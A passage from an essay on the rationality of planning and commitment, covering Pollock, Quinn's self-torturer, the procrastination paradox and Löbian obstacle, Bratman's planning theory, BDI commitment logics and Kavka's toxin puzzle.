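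He does not assume that deciding to do something guarantees doing it. In Pollock (2003), *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, someone sets out to make tea, puts the water on, and finds the cupboard empty. To allow for such cases, Pollock defines the expected utility of an action A as

P(the agent can try A) × [EV(trying A) − EV(doing nothing)]

where EV is the expected value and both values assume that the agent can try. The subtraction matters because some benefits will come whatever the agent does. Suppose you will get $10 in any case. You have an even chance of being able to do something that earns another $10, or you can certainly do something else that earns another $1. The uncertain option adds $5 on average and is the better one. If you multiplied the whole $20 by one half, you would get $10, and would wrongly prefer the certain $11.

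Pollock evaluates a simple sequence of steps by assuming that the agent, having tried the earlier ones, will try the next one if it can. If the 5% in the ten-step task is the chance that a tool breaks and makes the next step impossible, his method also gives −1.2. If it is the chance that the agent stops when it could continue, his method gives 20, because stopping in that way is not executing the plan. The plan is worth 20 if the agent carries it out whenever it can. Unless adopting the plan makes the agent do that, 20 is not a sound guide to whether to begin.

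Choosing between whole plans creates another difficulty, because an agent can nearly always think of a better one. Pollock describes an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the nearer office is better than delivering it to the farther one, but delivering it to the farther one and then recharging the robot's battery is better still. Delivering it to the nearer office and then recharging is better than either. A robot that kept a plan only if no alternative had a higher expected value would hardly ever keep one.

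The agent could avoid this by comparing complete plans for the rest of its existence, but no real agent can construct them. If a situation has just 300 features, each either present or absent, there are about 10⁹⁰ situations to plan for.

Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, starts from everything the agent has already decided to do, which he calls its master plan. Writing M for the master plan and C for a change to it, he holds that making the change is rational if and only if

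EV(M with the change C) > EV(M)

Such a change may add some plans and delete others. If a robot truck plans to buy fuel at one station and then finds a cheaper one, it should replace the old plan, not add a second stop. It doesn't have to redo all its other plans to make this change. Pollock distinguishes his rule from satisficing, which means accepting any plan that meets a set standard. A satisficer would keep the more expensive station if it met the standard, while Pollock's agent switches when it finds the better plan.

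An agent that follows this rule drops its plan only when it has found one it judges better, not merely because a better one must exist. But even a tiny gain is enough for it to switch, so an agent with noisy estimates can still drop a good plan for one that only appears better.

### Steps too small to matter

An agent may also fail to finish because no single delay seems to matter. The philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known example in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week he prefers to take the money. But at the highest settings he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give back the whole $10 million to return to 0.

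The self-torturer, as philosophers call him, can fail without any present bias. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the first to the last. No assignment of utilities fits these preferences, because the utilities would have to rise at every step and still end lower than they began. The ideal agent's preferences all fit on one scale, so it could work backwards to the best setting and stop there.

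One response is that some of his preferences must be mistaken. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse for him than the loss of $10 million, then the average step harms him by more than $10,000, and at least one step leaves him worse off. He might detect the harm by comparing each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. Critics can reply that if two settings feel exactly alike to him, it is hard to see what is wrong with choosing the one that pays more.

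Quinn's own answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This gives him definite guidance, but when he reaches that point he will still prefer to go one setting further. Quinn therefore has to explain why an earlier decision should outweigh a present preference.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman connected the puzzle with ordinary projects whose completion conditions are vague. Someone writing a book has not settled in advance exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a person who stops to listen to the radio while baking a cake. The baker would enjoy another millisecond of listening, and it would make no difference to the cake. The same is true a millisecond later, and a baker who keeps listening for this reason will end up with no cake.

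Tenenbaum denies that there is an ideal last moment to go back to the kitchen. At many moments the baker has heard a fair amount of radio and still has plenty of time to bake, and going back at any of them is rational. His theory therefore permits the baker to give up what they most prefer at the moment for the sake of the cake. It also requires them to do so some of the time, but does not specify when. A baker who never does has acted irrationally over the afternoon as a whole, but not at any particular moment. Tenenbaum concludes that knowing whether someone was rational at each moment is not enough to determine whether they were rational over the whole period.

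On this view, aiming for "enough" makes sense even for someone who can calculate perfectly, because when a goal is vague there may be no best combination of cake and radio to find. This explains why someone who leaves a good margin has made no mistake. But the theory does little to help someone who keeps putting off returning to work, since at each moment it permits them to wait a little longer.

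A decision theorist might treat the vagueness as uncertainty about a hidden limit. Suppose the cake is worth 60, each minute of radio is worth 1, and the last safe moment is equally likely to be anywhere between the 20th minute and the 40th. Listening is safe up to the 20th minute. The next minute brings a 1 in 20 chance of losing the cake, an expected loss of 3 for a gain of 1, and the risk rises with each later minute. The baker should stop at 20 minutes, even though the next minute will probably do no harm.

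Tenenbaum allows that there may be an exact limit that the baker cannot know. If so, the calculation is a serious reply to him, because someone can use expected utility to decide to stop before a limit they cannot locate. The reply is less convincing if no exact limit exists, because the baker then has no unknown fact to assign probabilities to. The point at which the risk begins may be just as vague as the limit.

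### Leaving it to a later self

The agent with the ten-step task trusts its later self too little to begin. An agent can also trust its later self so much that it never acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple version. An agent wants a button pressed at some time but does not care when. It can press the button now, or it can wait, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next moment. It reasons as follows:

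1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next moment, I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. I can trust that argument, so in both cases the button will get pressed.
4. It is therefore fine not to press the button now.

The agent waits. It reasons the same way at each later moment, so it never presses the button. Unlike Akerlof's sender, this agent gives the present no extra weight and does not expect to gain anything by delaying.

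The ideal agent worked backwards from the last stage of its task, but here there is no last stage. Let a press be worth 1 at any time and let never pressing be worth 0. If f is the best value available, Bellman's equation becomes

f = max(1, f)

where the 1 stands for pressing now and the f on the right stands for waiting. The solution is f = 1, since nothing better than a press is available, so waiting appears to be exactly as good as pressing. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting makes an apparently optimal choice every time and ends with 0. With a final deadline this could not happen, because at the last moment waiting would be worth 0 and the agent would press.

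Fallenstein and Soares formalise the paradox with an agent that has a default action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. The default is to press the button. To prove that waiting is as good, the agent has to know that whatever its later self proves is true. If both use the same formal theory, the theory must contain, for every statement φ, the principle

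if φ is provable in this theory, then φ

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. It shows that a theory of the relevant kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. A theory that proved this principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. For the false statement 0 = 1, the principle amounts to saying that the theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

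The simplest repair is to drop the principle. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot show that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. But for the same reason, it cannot justify even an obviously safe change to its own program if the new version relies on proofs in the same theory. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

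Another repair uses a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but not one that uses T₇. Each approval moves the agent down one level, so after seven approvals it is back at ZFC and cannot justify another in this way. If it also had to move down a level each time it put off pressing the button, it could put it off at most seven times.

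Fallenstein had also shown that there is an endless series of sound theories in which each trusts the next about a limited class of statements. These statements say that something holds at every time, and each time can be checked separately. An example is "at every time t, the system has not yet destroyed the world". If such a statement is false, a finite stretch of history will show it. "The button will get pressed eventually" is not such a statement, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone might still press it. An agent using these theories can approve successors indefinitely, but it cannot use this limited trust to argue that the button will get pressed.

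To apply this result to an agent that compares expected rewards, Fallenstein and Soares add up the rewards of all future periods and give later ones less weight, so that the total is finite. Events after a sufficiently distant date can then change the total only slightly, which allows them to put the comparison in the required form. Discounting also breaks the tie in the button problem. If each period of delay reduces the value of a press by 1%, the equation becomes

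f = max(1, 0.99f)

and pressing now is strictly better. This is not present bias, because the rate is the same for every period. The cost is that the agent must care less about later outcomes, which may not suit a goal that is meant to matter equally at all times. A 1% risk of breaking down before the next period would also make the agent press now, provided it took the risk into account. A little doubt about its later self, which could keep it from starting the ten-step task, helps it here.

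The paradox also arises without formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that it takes almost the same form in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces logic with an oracle that tells each agent in an endless line whether a later one will press the button. An agent presses only if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes to every agent, none of them presses, and no agent will ever discover the mistake by waiting, because there is always another agent to come.

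The underlying logical problem remains for agents with limited time and memory, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computation. Fallenstein and Soares considered their own repairs partial and left a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

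## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

The agents described so far have estimates of what will happen and preferences about it, which are roughly what philosophers call beliefs and desires. They use these to decide what to do at every step, so a bias or a bad guess can change their decision halfway through a task. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a separate kind of mental state, with standards that do not apply to desires. As van Zee, Doder and colleagues explain in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), someone who knows that two things are incompatible may still want both but cannot rationally intend both.

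Makowski sets out three features that Bratman found in intentions for the future, using Bratman's example of someone who intends to go to the Tanner Library later in the day. First, the intention controls conduct. If he still has it when the time comes and nothing interferes, he goes, whereas a desire to go would be only one consideration among others. Second, he tends not to reconsider the intention before then. Third, it gives him something further to work out, such as how to get there.

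Bratman asked why people form intentions in advance when they could wait and decide at the moment of acting. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and an agent with limited resources can't do all of it at that moment. Another is that intentions help people coordinate. If Ana intends to be at the housing office at ten on Monday, she can arrange to meet a friend nearby at eleven, and the friend can rely on the arrangement.

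Intentions can serve this purpose only if they fit together. Bratman and colleagues require an agent's plans to be consistent, meaning that the agent could carry out all of them if its beliefs were true. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book that afternoon, but it may be consistent with a plan simply to buy the book, since one could use a credit card.

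Intentions also require means-end coherence. As time passes, the agent has to fill in its plan with the steps it believes are necessary for success. Someone who intends to see a dentist this spring doesn't violate this requirement by having no appointment in March, but does violate it if the last free appointment is about to be taken and they still haven't booked one.

A bounded agent needs stable plans, because a plan it constantly reconsiders saves it no deliberation. It also needs partial plans, which are easier to keep stable because they fix fewer details in advance. If events have an independent 5% chance of upsetting each detail, a plan that fixes ten details has about a 60% chance of surviving intact, while one that fixes three has about an 86% chance.

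### A design for a bounded agent

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues used these ideas to outline an artificial agent. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, and the first is to fix a terminal's display.

At this stage Rosie has only an end. A component called the means-end reasoner takes each partial plan and produces options for completing it, and a deliberation process weighs them. Rosie knows that picture tubes often burn out, assumes this one has, and forms the intention to replace it. The intention becomes part of the plan, and Rosie sets off with a new tube.

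On arriving, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. A second source of options, the opportunity analyser, responds to changes in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, and here it produces the option of turning the contrast up. A compatibility filter checks every option, from either source, against the agent's existing plans. Turning up the contrast is incompatible with mending the display by replacing the tube, so with this filter alone, Rosie would never consider it.

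A filter override works alongside the filter and specifies when an incompatible option should be considered anyway, which could include when it is a much cheaper repair. The override reopens the question of replacing the tube, and Rosie deliberates and turns up the contrast instead. An option compatible with the plan, such as collecting a cable on the way, would have gone straight to deliberation.

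This arrangement saves effort only if filtering takes much less work than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks little more than whether two actions overlap in time or place, and fast methods exist for this check. They accept that such a filter may let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block some that do not.

The design also explains how Ana could have finished her claim. On Sunday, a pleasant afternoon out was incompatible with her plan to fill in the form. If she had been built this way, the filter would have blocked the outing, and she would never have compared the two. This protection depends on the override conditions. If any sufficiently tempting alternative can reopen the question, the agent will deliberate just when its bias is strongest.

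An override can reopen a plan needlessly or fail to reopen one when it should. Bratman and colleagues classify what can happen to an incompatible option and illustrate each case with something Rosie discovers on arrival.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie deliberate? | Effect that deliberation has, or would have had | Was that the better course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes | Changes the plan to a much cheaper repair | Yes |
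| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Changes the plan, after a complicated comparison | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Leaves the plan as it was | No |
| There is a spare tube on site, worse than Rosie's | No | Would have left the plan as it was | Yes |
| The spare tube is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Would have changed the plan | No |
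| The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing would disrupt important jobs | No | Would have changed the plan | Yes |

They call Rosie cautious on occasions when it deliberates about an option incompatible with its plans, and bold when it does not. Later researchers use the same words for standing policies, calling an agent bold if it finishes its current plan before reconsidering and cautious if it reconsiders at every opportunity.

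With the old tube that is likely to fail again, Rosie does what it would have done anyway, only later, so the finished repair doesn't show that it deliberated. In the last row, Rosie fits a worse tube than one it knows about and would have chosen the better one if it had deliberated. This is still not a design fault, because the effort of comparing the tubes and switching would have outweighed the benefit.

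No override can avoid every bad row. One that triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change would need the result beforehand, and the agent could then adopt the change without deliberating. So a designer has to choose rules for kinds of cases. Suppose the time spent deliberating is worth 2 on average. If tubes are expensive and one proposed alternative in five saves 30, reconsidering brings an average gain of 6 and is a good rule, though it wastes time in four cases out of five. If the choice is between two similar tubes, and the other one is better by 1 half the time, the average gain is 0.5 and Rosie should carry on. It will then sometimes pass over a better tube that it could have compared at a glance.

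Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust these thresholds itself, raising them when it notices a lot of fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices missed opportunities. They did not test the design in that paper, but Pollack and others later ran experiments on such filters.

### When a committed agent may let go

An override tells an agent when to reopen a question but not what would justify giving up the goal. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly when an agent can drop a goal. Their basic notion is the persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, has the goal that p become true, and will keep that goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. In a notation close to theirs:

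P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ [GOAL(x, ◇p) U (BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p))]

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇ "at some time from now on" and □ "at all times from now on". The formula A U B means that A holds until B does, or forever if B never does. The two beliefs after the U are the release conditions.

Many goals have a reason behind them that can also disappear. A relativised persistent goal names such a reason, q, and adds a third release condition, the belief that q is false:

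P-GOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ [GOAL(x, ◇p) U (BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q))]

If getting the deposit back had been a persistent goal of the basic kind, Ana could not have dropped it on Sunday, since she believed neither that she had the money nor that she could never get it. If the goal was relativised, whether she could drop it depends on q, her reason for having it. If q was that she needed the money for her next rent, that had not changed, so she could not drop the goal. If q was that the claim was worth the trouble, she could drop the goal because a dull afternoon was enough to make her stop believing that.

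An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark indicates a test, and the semicolon means "and then". The agent's goal is to have believed that it was about to do a, and then to have done a, so doing a by accident does not fulfil the intention.

An agent can drop a persistent goal p as achieved only if it believes that p is true now. This condition solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982 and that van Zee and colleagues retell. Someone has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley, a problem-solving program, has to rescue her. Dudley makes a plan and records that the plan will work. According to its records, Nell is no longer in danger, so Dudley deletes the plan as unnecessary. Nell is then in danger again, and the cycle repeats. With a persistent goal, Dudley could not stop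 merely because it expected to succeed.

### One task under three kinds of commitment

Cohen and Levesque built intentions out of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intentions as a third basic state beside them. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. This allowed them to write down different strategies of commitment as separate rules and compare them. Each rule says how long an agent keeps an intention to bring about φ:

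- A blind agent keeps it until BEL(φ), that is, until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), so it may also stop once it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ), so it may also stop once success is no longer among its goals.

"Optional" means that something holds in at least one of the futures open to the agent. Here is Ana's claim under each rule.

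| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord pays | May stop | May stop | May stop |
| Ana learns that nobody can pay her any more | Goes on | May stop | May stop |
| She inherits money and gives up the goal of recovering the deposit | Goes on | Goes on | May stop |
| The form looks dull on Sunday | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on only if she keeps the goal |

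The open-minded agent may stop when success is impossible because Rao and Georgeff require agents to believe that their goals are achievable. Once Ana stops believing that she can get the money, getting it can no longer be her goal. The last row shows a limit of open-minded commitment. The rule prevents an agent from dropping an intention while it keeps the goal, but it does not restrict what may make the agent give up the goal. If a dull afternoon can make Ana do so, the rule does not protect her intention.

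Single-minded commitment would have kept her working on Sunday, but it would also have kept her working after the inheritance. Under blind commitment, an agent's intention can end only when the agent believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff also require every intention to end at some time, so that an agent cannot put off acting on it forever. Every blindly committed agent must therefore come to believe that it has succeeded, even at an impossible task. An agent with only true beliefs could not follow both rules if its task were impossible.

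Rao and Georgeff point out that this result doesn't depend on the agent acting on its intentions. They also proved a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal if it does only what it intends and keeps believing the goal is attainable as it acts. Both results describe how such an agent would behave, but they don't give a method for keeping an agent from waiting forever, as the button-pressing agent did.

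Rao and Georgeff also disagreed with Cohen and Levesque about how goals relate to beliefs. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, whatever an agent believes is also one of its goals. Since its goals must be consistent, an agent that believes p will never be true has to drop p as a goal. But every fact the agent considers inevitable also becomes a goal, such as the earth being round. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts without having pain as a goal.

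One mixed strategy is to be open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. The agent may change its aims, but it will not reconsider a means it has chosen. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), show why rigidity about means can be a fault. An agent wants to quench its thirst and goes to a shop to buy a can of soda, but the soda has sold out. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a well-known programming language for such systems, may drop the whole goal because the next step is blocked. Agents written in another family of languages may wait indefinitely for more soda, even though the shop has water.

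Sardina and Padgham's own language lets the agent drop the soda and buy water while keeping the goal that the soda was meant to serve. It abandons a blocked approach only when it has another that it can act on, and otherwise waits. The programmer writes a goal as

Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f)

where P is a procedure, φₛ the condition for success and φ_f the condition for failure. If P finishes without bringing about φₛ, the agent tries again. If φₛ becomes true partway through, even by luck, the agent stops. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* adds rules for suspending goals as well as for aborting them, so an agent that stops work need not give up the goal.

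### Release conditions that are too strict or too weak

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objected that Cohen and Levesque's agent can't give up easily enough. Joe intends to go to Mars, learns what the training involves, and decides he does not want to go through it. He has not reached Mars and still could, so the theory does not let him drop the goal. Relativising the goal to his reason does not let him drop it either, because he wanted to get into the history books as a pioneer of space travel, and that reason still holds.

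One could loosen the conditions to let Joe stop when p would come about without significant effort on his part, or when p had become too demanding to pursue. But Singh argues that the rule would then only require keeping an intention for as long as it is useful. That is a tautology, and it makes intentions redundant, because an agent that follows it must work out at every moment what is best, which commitment was supposed to make unnecessary.

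A defender of Cohen and Levesque could choose a better q for Joe, such as "the training is bearable". This makes the goal easier to drop without making the rule empty, although Joe would have to foresee what might put him off. A planning theorist could reply more generally that an agent can allow excessive cost as a ground for stopping without constantly checking for it. Rosie's override, for instance, determines when costs are compared. Singh's charge is then fair against an agent that applies the loosened rule continuously, but not against one that applies it only when something triggers a review.

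Singh's own solution is to treat commitment as a budget. When an agent adopts an intention, it sets its commitment c equal to the benefit it expects from achieving the goal. Each action it takes towards the goal, at a cost of u, reduces the commitment:

c → c − u

The agent has to deliberate again when every action it could take next requires more resources than remain. It can then drop the intention or renew it with a new commitment.

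Ana expected a benefit of 16 from her claim. Her commitment would have fallen to 12 after she collected the papers, 7 after she filled in the form and 4 after she handed it in, so she would never have had to reconsider. If collecting the papers had cost 13, she would have had only 3 left on Sunday, less than the 5 that the form would cost. She would then have had to review her plan, and would have found that finishing was still worth 16 − 8 = 8. Past spending can trigger a review under this rule, but it does not count as a reason to stop, so the rule is compatible with ignoring sunk costs.

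Singh also derives the order of priorities needed in the soda example. Anything an agent uses for a means is also used for the end it serves, so he concludes that an agent should never be more committed to its means than to its end. For example, if Joe finds another way to become famous, he can give up on Mars.

His rules specify when an agent must deliberate but do not forbid it from deliberating at other times. Ana could have had 12 left in her budget and still reopened the question on Sunday because the weather was fine. A budget therefore limits overcommitment better than it prevents premature quitting, and an agent needs something like a filter to prevent the latter.

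### Commitments with dates

Van Zee and colleagues list other complaints against the 1990 theory. Nobody worked out basic mathematical properties of its logic, such as whether a computer could always decide if a statement is valid. The theory also never analysed the further reasons an agent might have for dropping a persistent goal. A textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the approach "the road to hell", and most later logics followed Rao and Georgeff in taking intention as basic.

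Their own theory starts from a different omission, the handling of time. An agent can be committed to each of its goals and still fail because it schedules them badly. They imagine three versions of a household robot called Bobby. The first puts every new order first, so it finishes nothing. It turns back from buying beer to clean the house, then leaves before mopping to clear snow off a car. The second keeps its orders but delays each one until the last moment, and a raised bridge makes it reach the shop minutes after closing time. The third gives each task a time but can't rearrange its schedule. When it is told at noon to clean the house, it cleans for three hours and misses the shopping scheduled for two.

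In the theory, an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and a time. The agent stores these pairs alongside its beliefs, and separates the beliefs that depend on its intentions from those that do not. If Bobby intends to buy food, it may therefore believe that it will be able to cook, and make plans based on that belief. If it drops the shopping, it also drops that belief and any plans based on it. The separation also lets Dudley keep believing that Nell is in danger while it plans to save her, because that belief would not depend on the plan.

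An action's preconditions work differently from its results. Someone who intends to take the train to Paris tomorrow doesn't have to believe that there are tickets left, but can't believe that there are none:

I(α) implies ¬B(¬pre(α))

where I(α) means that the agent intends α, B that it believes something, and pre(α) is whatever must hold for α to be possible. The requirement has to cover all the agent's intentions together. Bobby may have enough money for food and enough for cleaning equipment, but not enough for both. Each intention passes the test alone, but the pair fails, so Bobby can't keep both.

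Van Zee and colleagues call an agent's beliefs and intentions coherent when the agent could carry out everything it intends, and the agent stays committed as long as they are coherent. Commitment therefore ends when an intention conflicts with a new belief or with another intention. This explains why learning one fact may force an agent to drop a whole series of plans, something a theory of single goals does not show.

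But the test ignores what the agent is willing to do. If Bobby could rob a bank between its two shopping trips, the plan to buy food and equipment would be coherent, even if Bobby would do anything to avoid robbing a bank. The theory also assumes that the agent has already decided to adopt a new intention, and only determines which old ones must go. The first Bobby went wrong earlier, when it decided to accept every new order. To prevent that, the part of the agent that makes decisions would need its own filter.

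### Intentions that lapse

Under all these rules, an agent drops an intention because of something it has come to believe or stopped wanting. Makowski objects that people sometimes let an intention go without reopening the question. He distinguishes inertia, an intention's tendency to last until the time to act, from stability in Bratman's sense, which includes being ready to reconsider when that is sensible. He argues that neither covers an agent who changes course smoothly as conditions change, so he adds a norm, plasticity, which requires planners to expect change and have alternatives ready.

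Makowski gives the example of Mark, a businessman preparing to merge his company with another. Mark reorganises his staff, spends money on advertising and considers no other outcome. The other company then finds a better offer and withdraws, and Mark's company suffers heavy losses. Makowski concludes that the benefits of sticking to a plan depend on how stable the surroundings are.

Bratman did consider the surroundings, though mainly through the agent's sensitivity to them. He wrote in 1987 that someone always on the alert for dangers would have less stable plans, which might prevent harm but might also make the person fearful in a way that undermined their long-term interests. The 1988 design can already handle much of what Makowski describes. When the traveller learns of the tsunami, his plan to visit that part of Japan becomes inconsistent with his beliefs, so he has to give it up, with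 no weighing needed. His larger plan to see Asia now lacks a means, and means-end coherence requires him to look for one, which leads him to Singapore. Mark fixed too much too early, which partial plans are meant to prevent.

This reply works when a new belief explains the change, but not when Ana may have just left the folder on a shelf and forgotten it. *Resisting, recognizing, and returning*, a review of research on persistence, points out that people pause and resume everyday goals many times, and can fail to persist because they did not act, without having given up. Rao and Georgeff's logic does not distinguish forgetting from quitting, so a single-minded agent that forgets its intention has broken the rule.

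A planning theorist can say that Ana's plan becomes incoherent as the deadline approaches and the form is still blank. That identifies the fault, but Ana also needs some way to remember to look at the shelf. Bratman and colleagues seem to have recognized this need, because their list of procedures still to be designed includes one for detecting threats to means-end coherence. An agent with such a procedure would notice the blank form in time.

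### Planning before intending

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes the place Bratman gave intentions in planning. It attributes two claims to him: that people form an intention before they plan, which ends their deliberation, and that they then switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. It argues that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their choices, counts against both.

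In the model-based version of reinforcement learning, the agent learns how valuable outcomes are and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then simulate sequences of actions before taking any. Researchers test for this with tasks in two stages. Suppose that choosing X leads to room 1 with probability 0.7 and to room 2 with probability 0.3, that choosing Y reverses these chances, and that the best option is worth 0.2 in room 1 and 0.8 in room 2. Then

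X: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38
Y: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

and the agent should choose Y. If it learns that room 1 now pays 1, X rises to 0.94 and Y to 0.86, and it should switch to X at once, without having to discover by trial that X has become better. Sensitivity of this kind is common in experiments with complex choices, and *Plans, Planning, and Intention* takes it as evidence that planning simply is the simulation of future decisions. If so, planning is itself deliberation, and an intention can at best accompany it. The agent also chooses ends and means together, since it values an outcome only by simulating ways of reaching it. Someone deciding whether to get a drink may simulate that choice together with the movements of the arm.

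Planning theorists can accept much of this. Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991) describes Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who can keep his seat, worth 200 to him, or stand for the Senate, where winning is worth 300 and losing 100. He should stand for the Senate if his chance of winning is above one half, and he can first commission a poll to help judge that chance. Phil compares whole courses of action, including the poll, before he intends any of them. Planning, in the sense of working out what to do, can therefore come before an intention.

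Deliberation can continue after an agent forms an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe it as a continuing activity in which each intention settles one question and raises the next. If Phil decides to stand for the Senate, he no longer asks whether to stand, but he has to ask how to pay for a campaign. He has switched from ends to means in the sense that different questions are now open, though he may have thought about some of the means before deciding.

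The simulation also has to leave out some options. Phil knows that he could retire, but he never gives it serious thought. A bounded agent cannot simulate all of the millions of possible sequences, and its existing intentions are one way to decide which to omit.

After the simulation, the agent can keep the best sequence and follow it, or run the simulation again at every step, which takes more computation and allows more errors. In reinforcement learning, agents can keep to a course by using "options", the bundles of small actions that *Plans, Planning, and Intention* mentions. Richard Sutton and colleagues, who introduced options, gave each one a condition for ending it, much like a release condition. Two-stage experiments show that people take later choices into account when they make the first one. To test whether people also form intentions in Bratman's sense, an experimenter would have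 to change the payoffs slightly after the first choice and see whether people stick to their course when a new simulation would favour another.

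## Is it rational to carry out a plan one would no longer choose?

Halfway through a plan, an agent can ask whether it would choose the rest of the plan now. If it would, its earlier commitment seems to add nothing, since it would take the next step anyway. If it would not, taking that step seems irrational, because the agent now thinks another option is better. Hinchman (2017) describes the same difficulty in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. Intending to do something seems to make it rational to follow through, even for someone who would drop the intention on reconsidering it. Yet one would expect what is rational at the moment of acting to depend on the person's outlook at that moment.

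The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one now knows. Bratman quotes this view in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) to reject it. If Davidson is right, an agent who changes their mind about the reasons for a plan has no cause to keep to it.

### Bootstrapping and rule-worship

One argument for carrying out the plan is that deciding to do something adds a reason to do it, but this faces two objections. Suppose an evening at the theatre is worth 10 to someone and a concert is worth 11. If deciding on the theatre added 2 to its value, the worse choice would become the better one merely because the person had made it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) also points out a risk of double counting. People normally base an intention on their ranking of the options,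 so counting both the intention and the ranking counts the same reasons twice.

Yet intentions do seem to make some actions rational. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) imagines offering someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. The person had no reason to mow it before agreeing, but nobody would call them irrational for mowing it afterwards, even though they already have the money.

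Some philosophers explain this by saying that an intention itself gives a reason to act. The philosopher Howard Sobel mocked that idea as "presto!" magic. He suggested instead that a person might make a decision irrevocable in her head, much as she could handcuff herself to the stove to keep from answering the door. Mintoff replies that such a person no longer has an intention. She may be struggling against the handcuffs, and she can't change her mind even if she sees that she has made a mistake.

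An intention can also matter indirectly. Bratman described three ways this can happen in 1987, though he did not endorse them as a general answer. The agent may want to be steadfast, may take her intention as evidence of what she will do and arrange other things around it, or may take it as evidence that the action is best. None of these involves bootstrapping, but an agent may have an intention when none of them applies.

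Another approach justifies a general habit of keeping to plans by its good results, and then justifies each action by the habit. J. J. C. Smart had criticized the same reasoning in ethics. Some utilitarians defend the rule of keeping promises by its consequences and then condemn every breach of it, even when breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do the most good. Smart called this "rule-worship". The same charge seems to apply to an agent that keeps a plan because keeping plans usually has good results, even though it can see that keeping this one will not.

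### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which having an intention is valuable but acting on it is not. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you have it, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

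A million dollars is worth a day's illness, but you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. You therefore expect not to drink it, and someone who expects this does not intend to drink. Planning to form the intention and change your mind later doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. The contract also rules out commitment devices, such as promising to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink.

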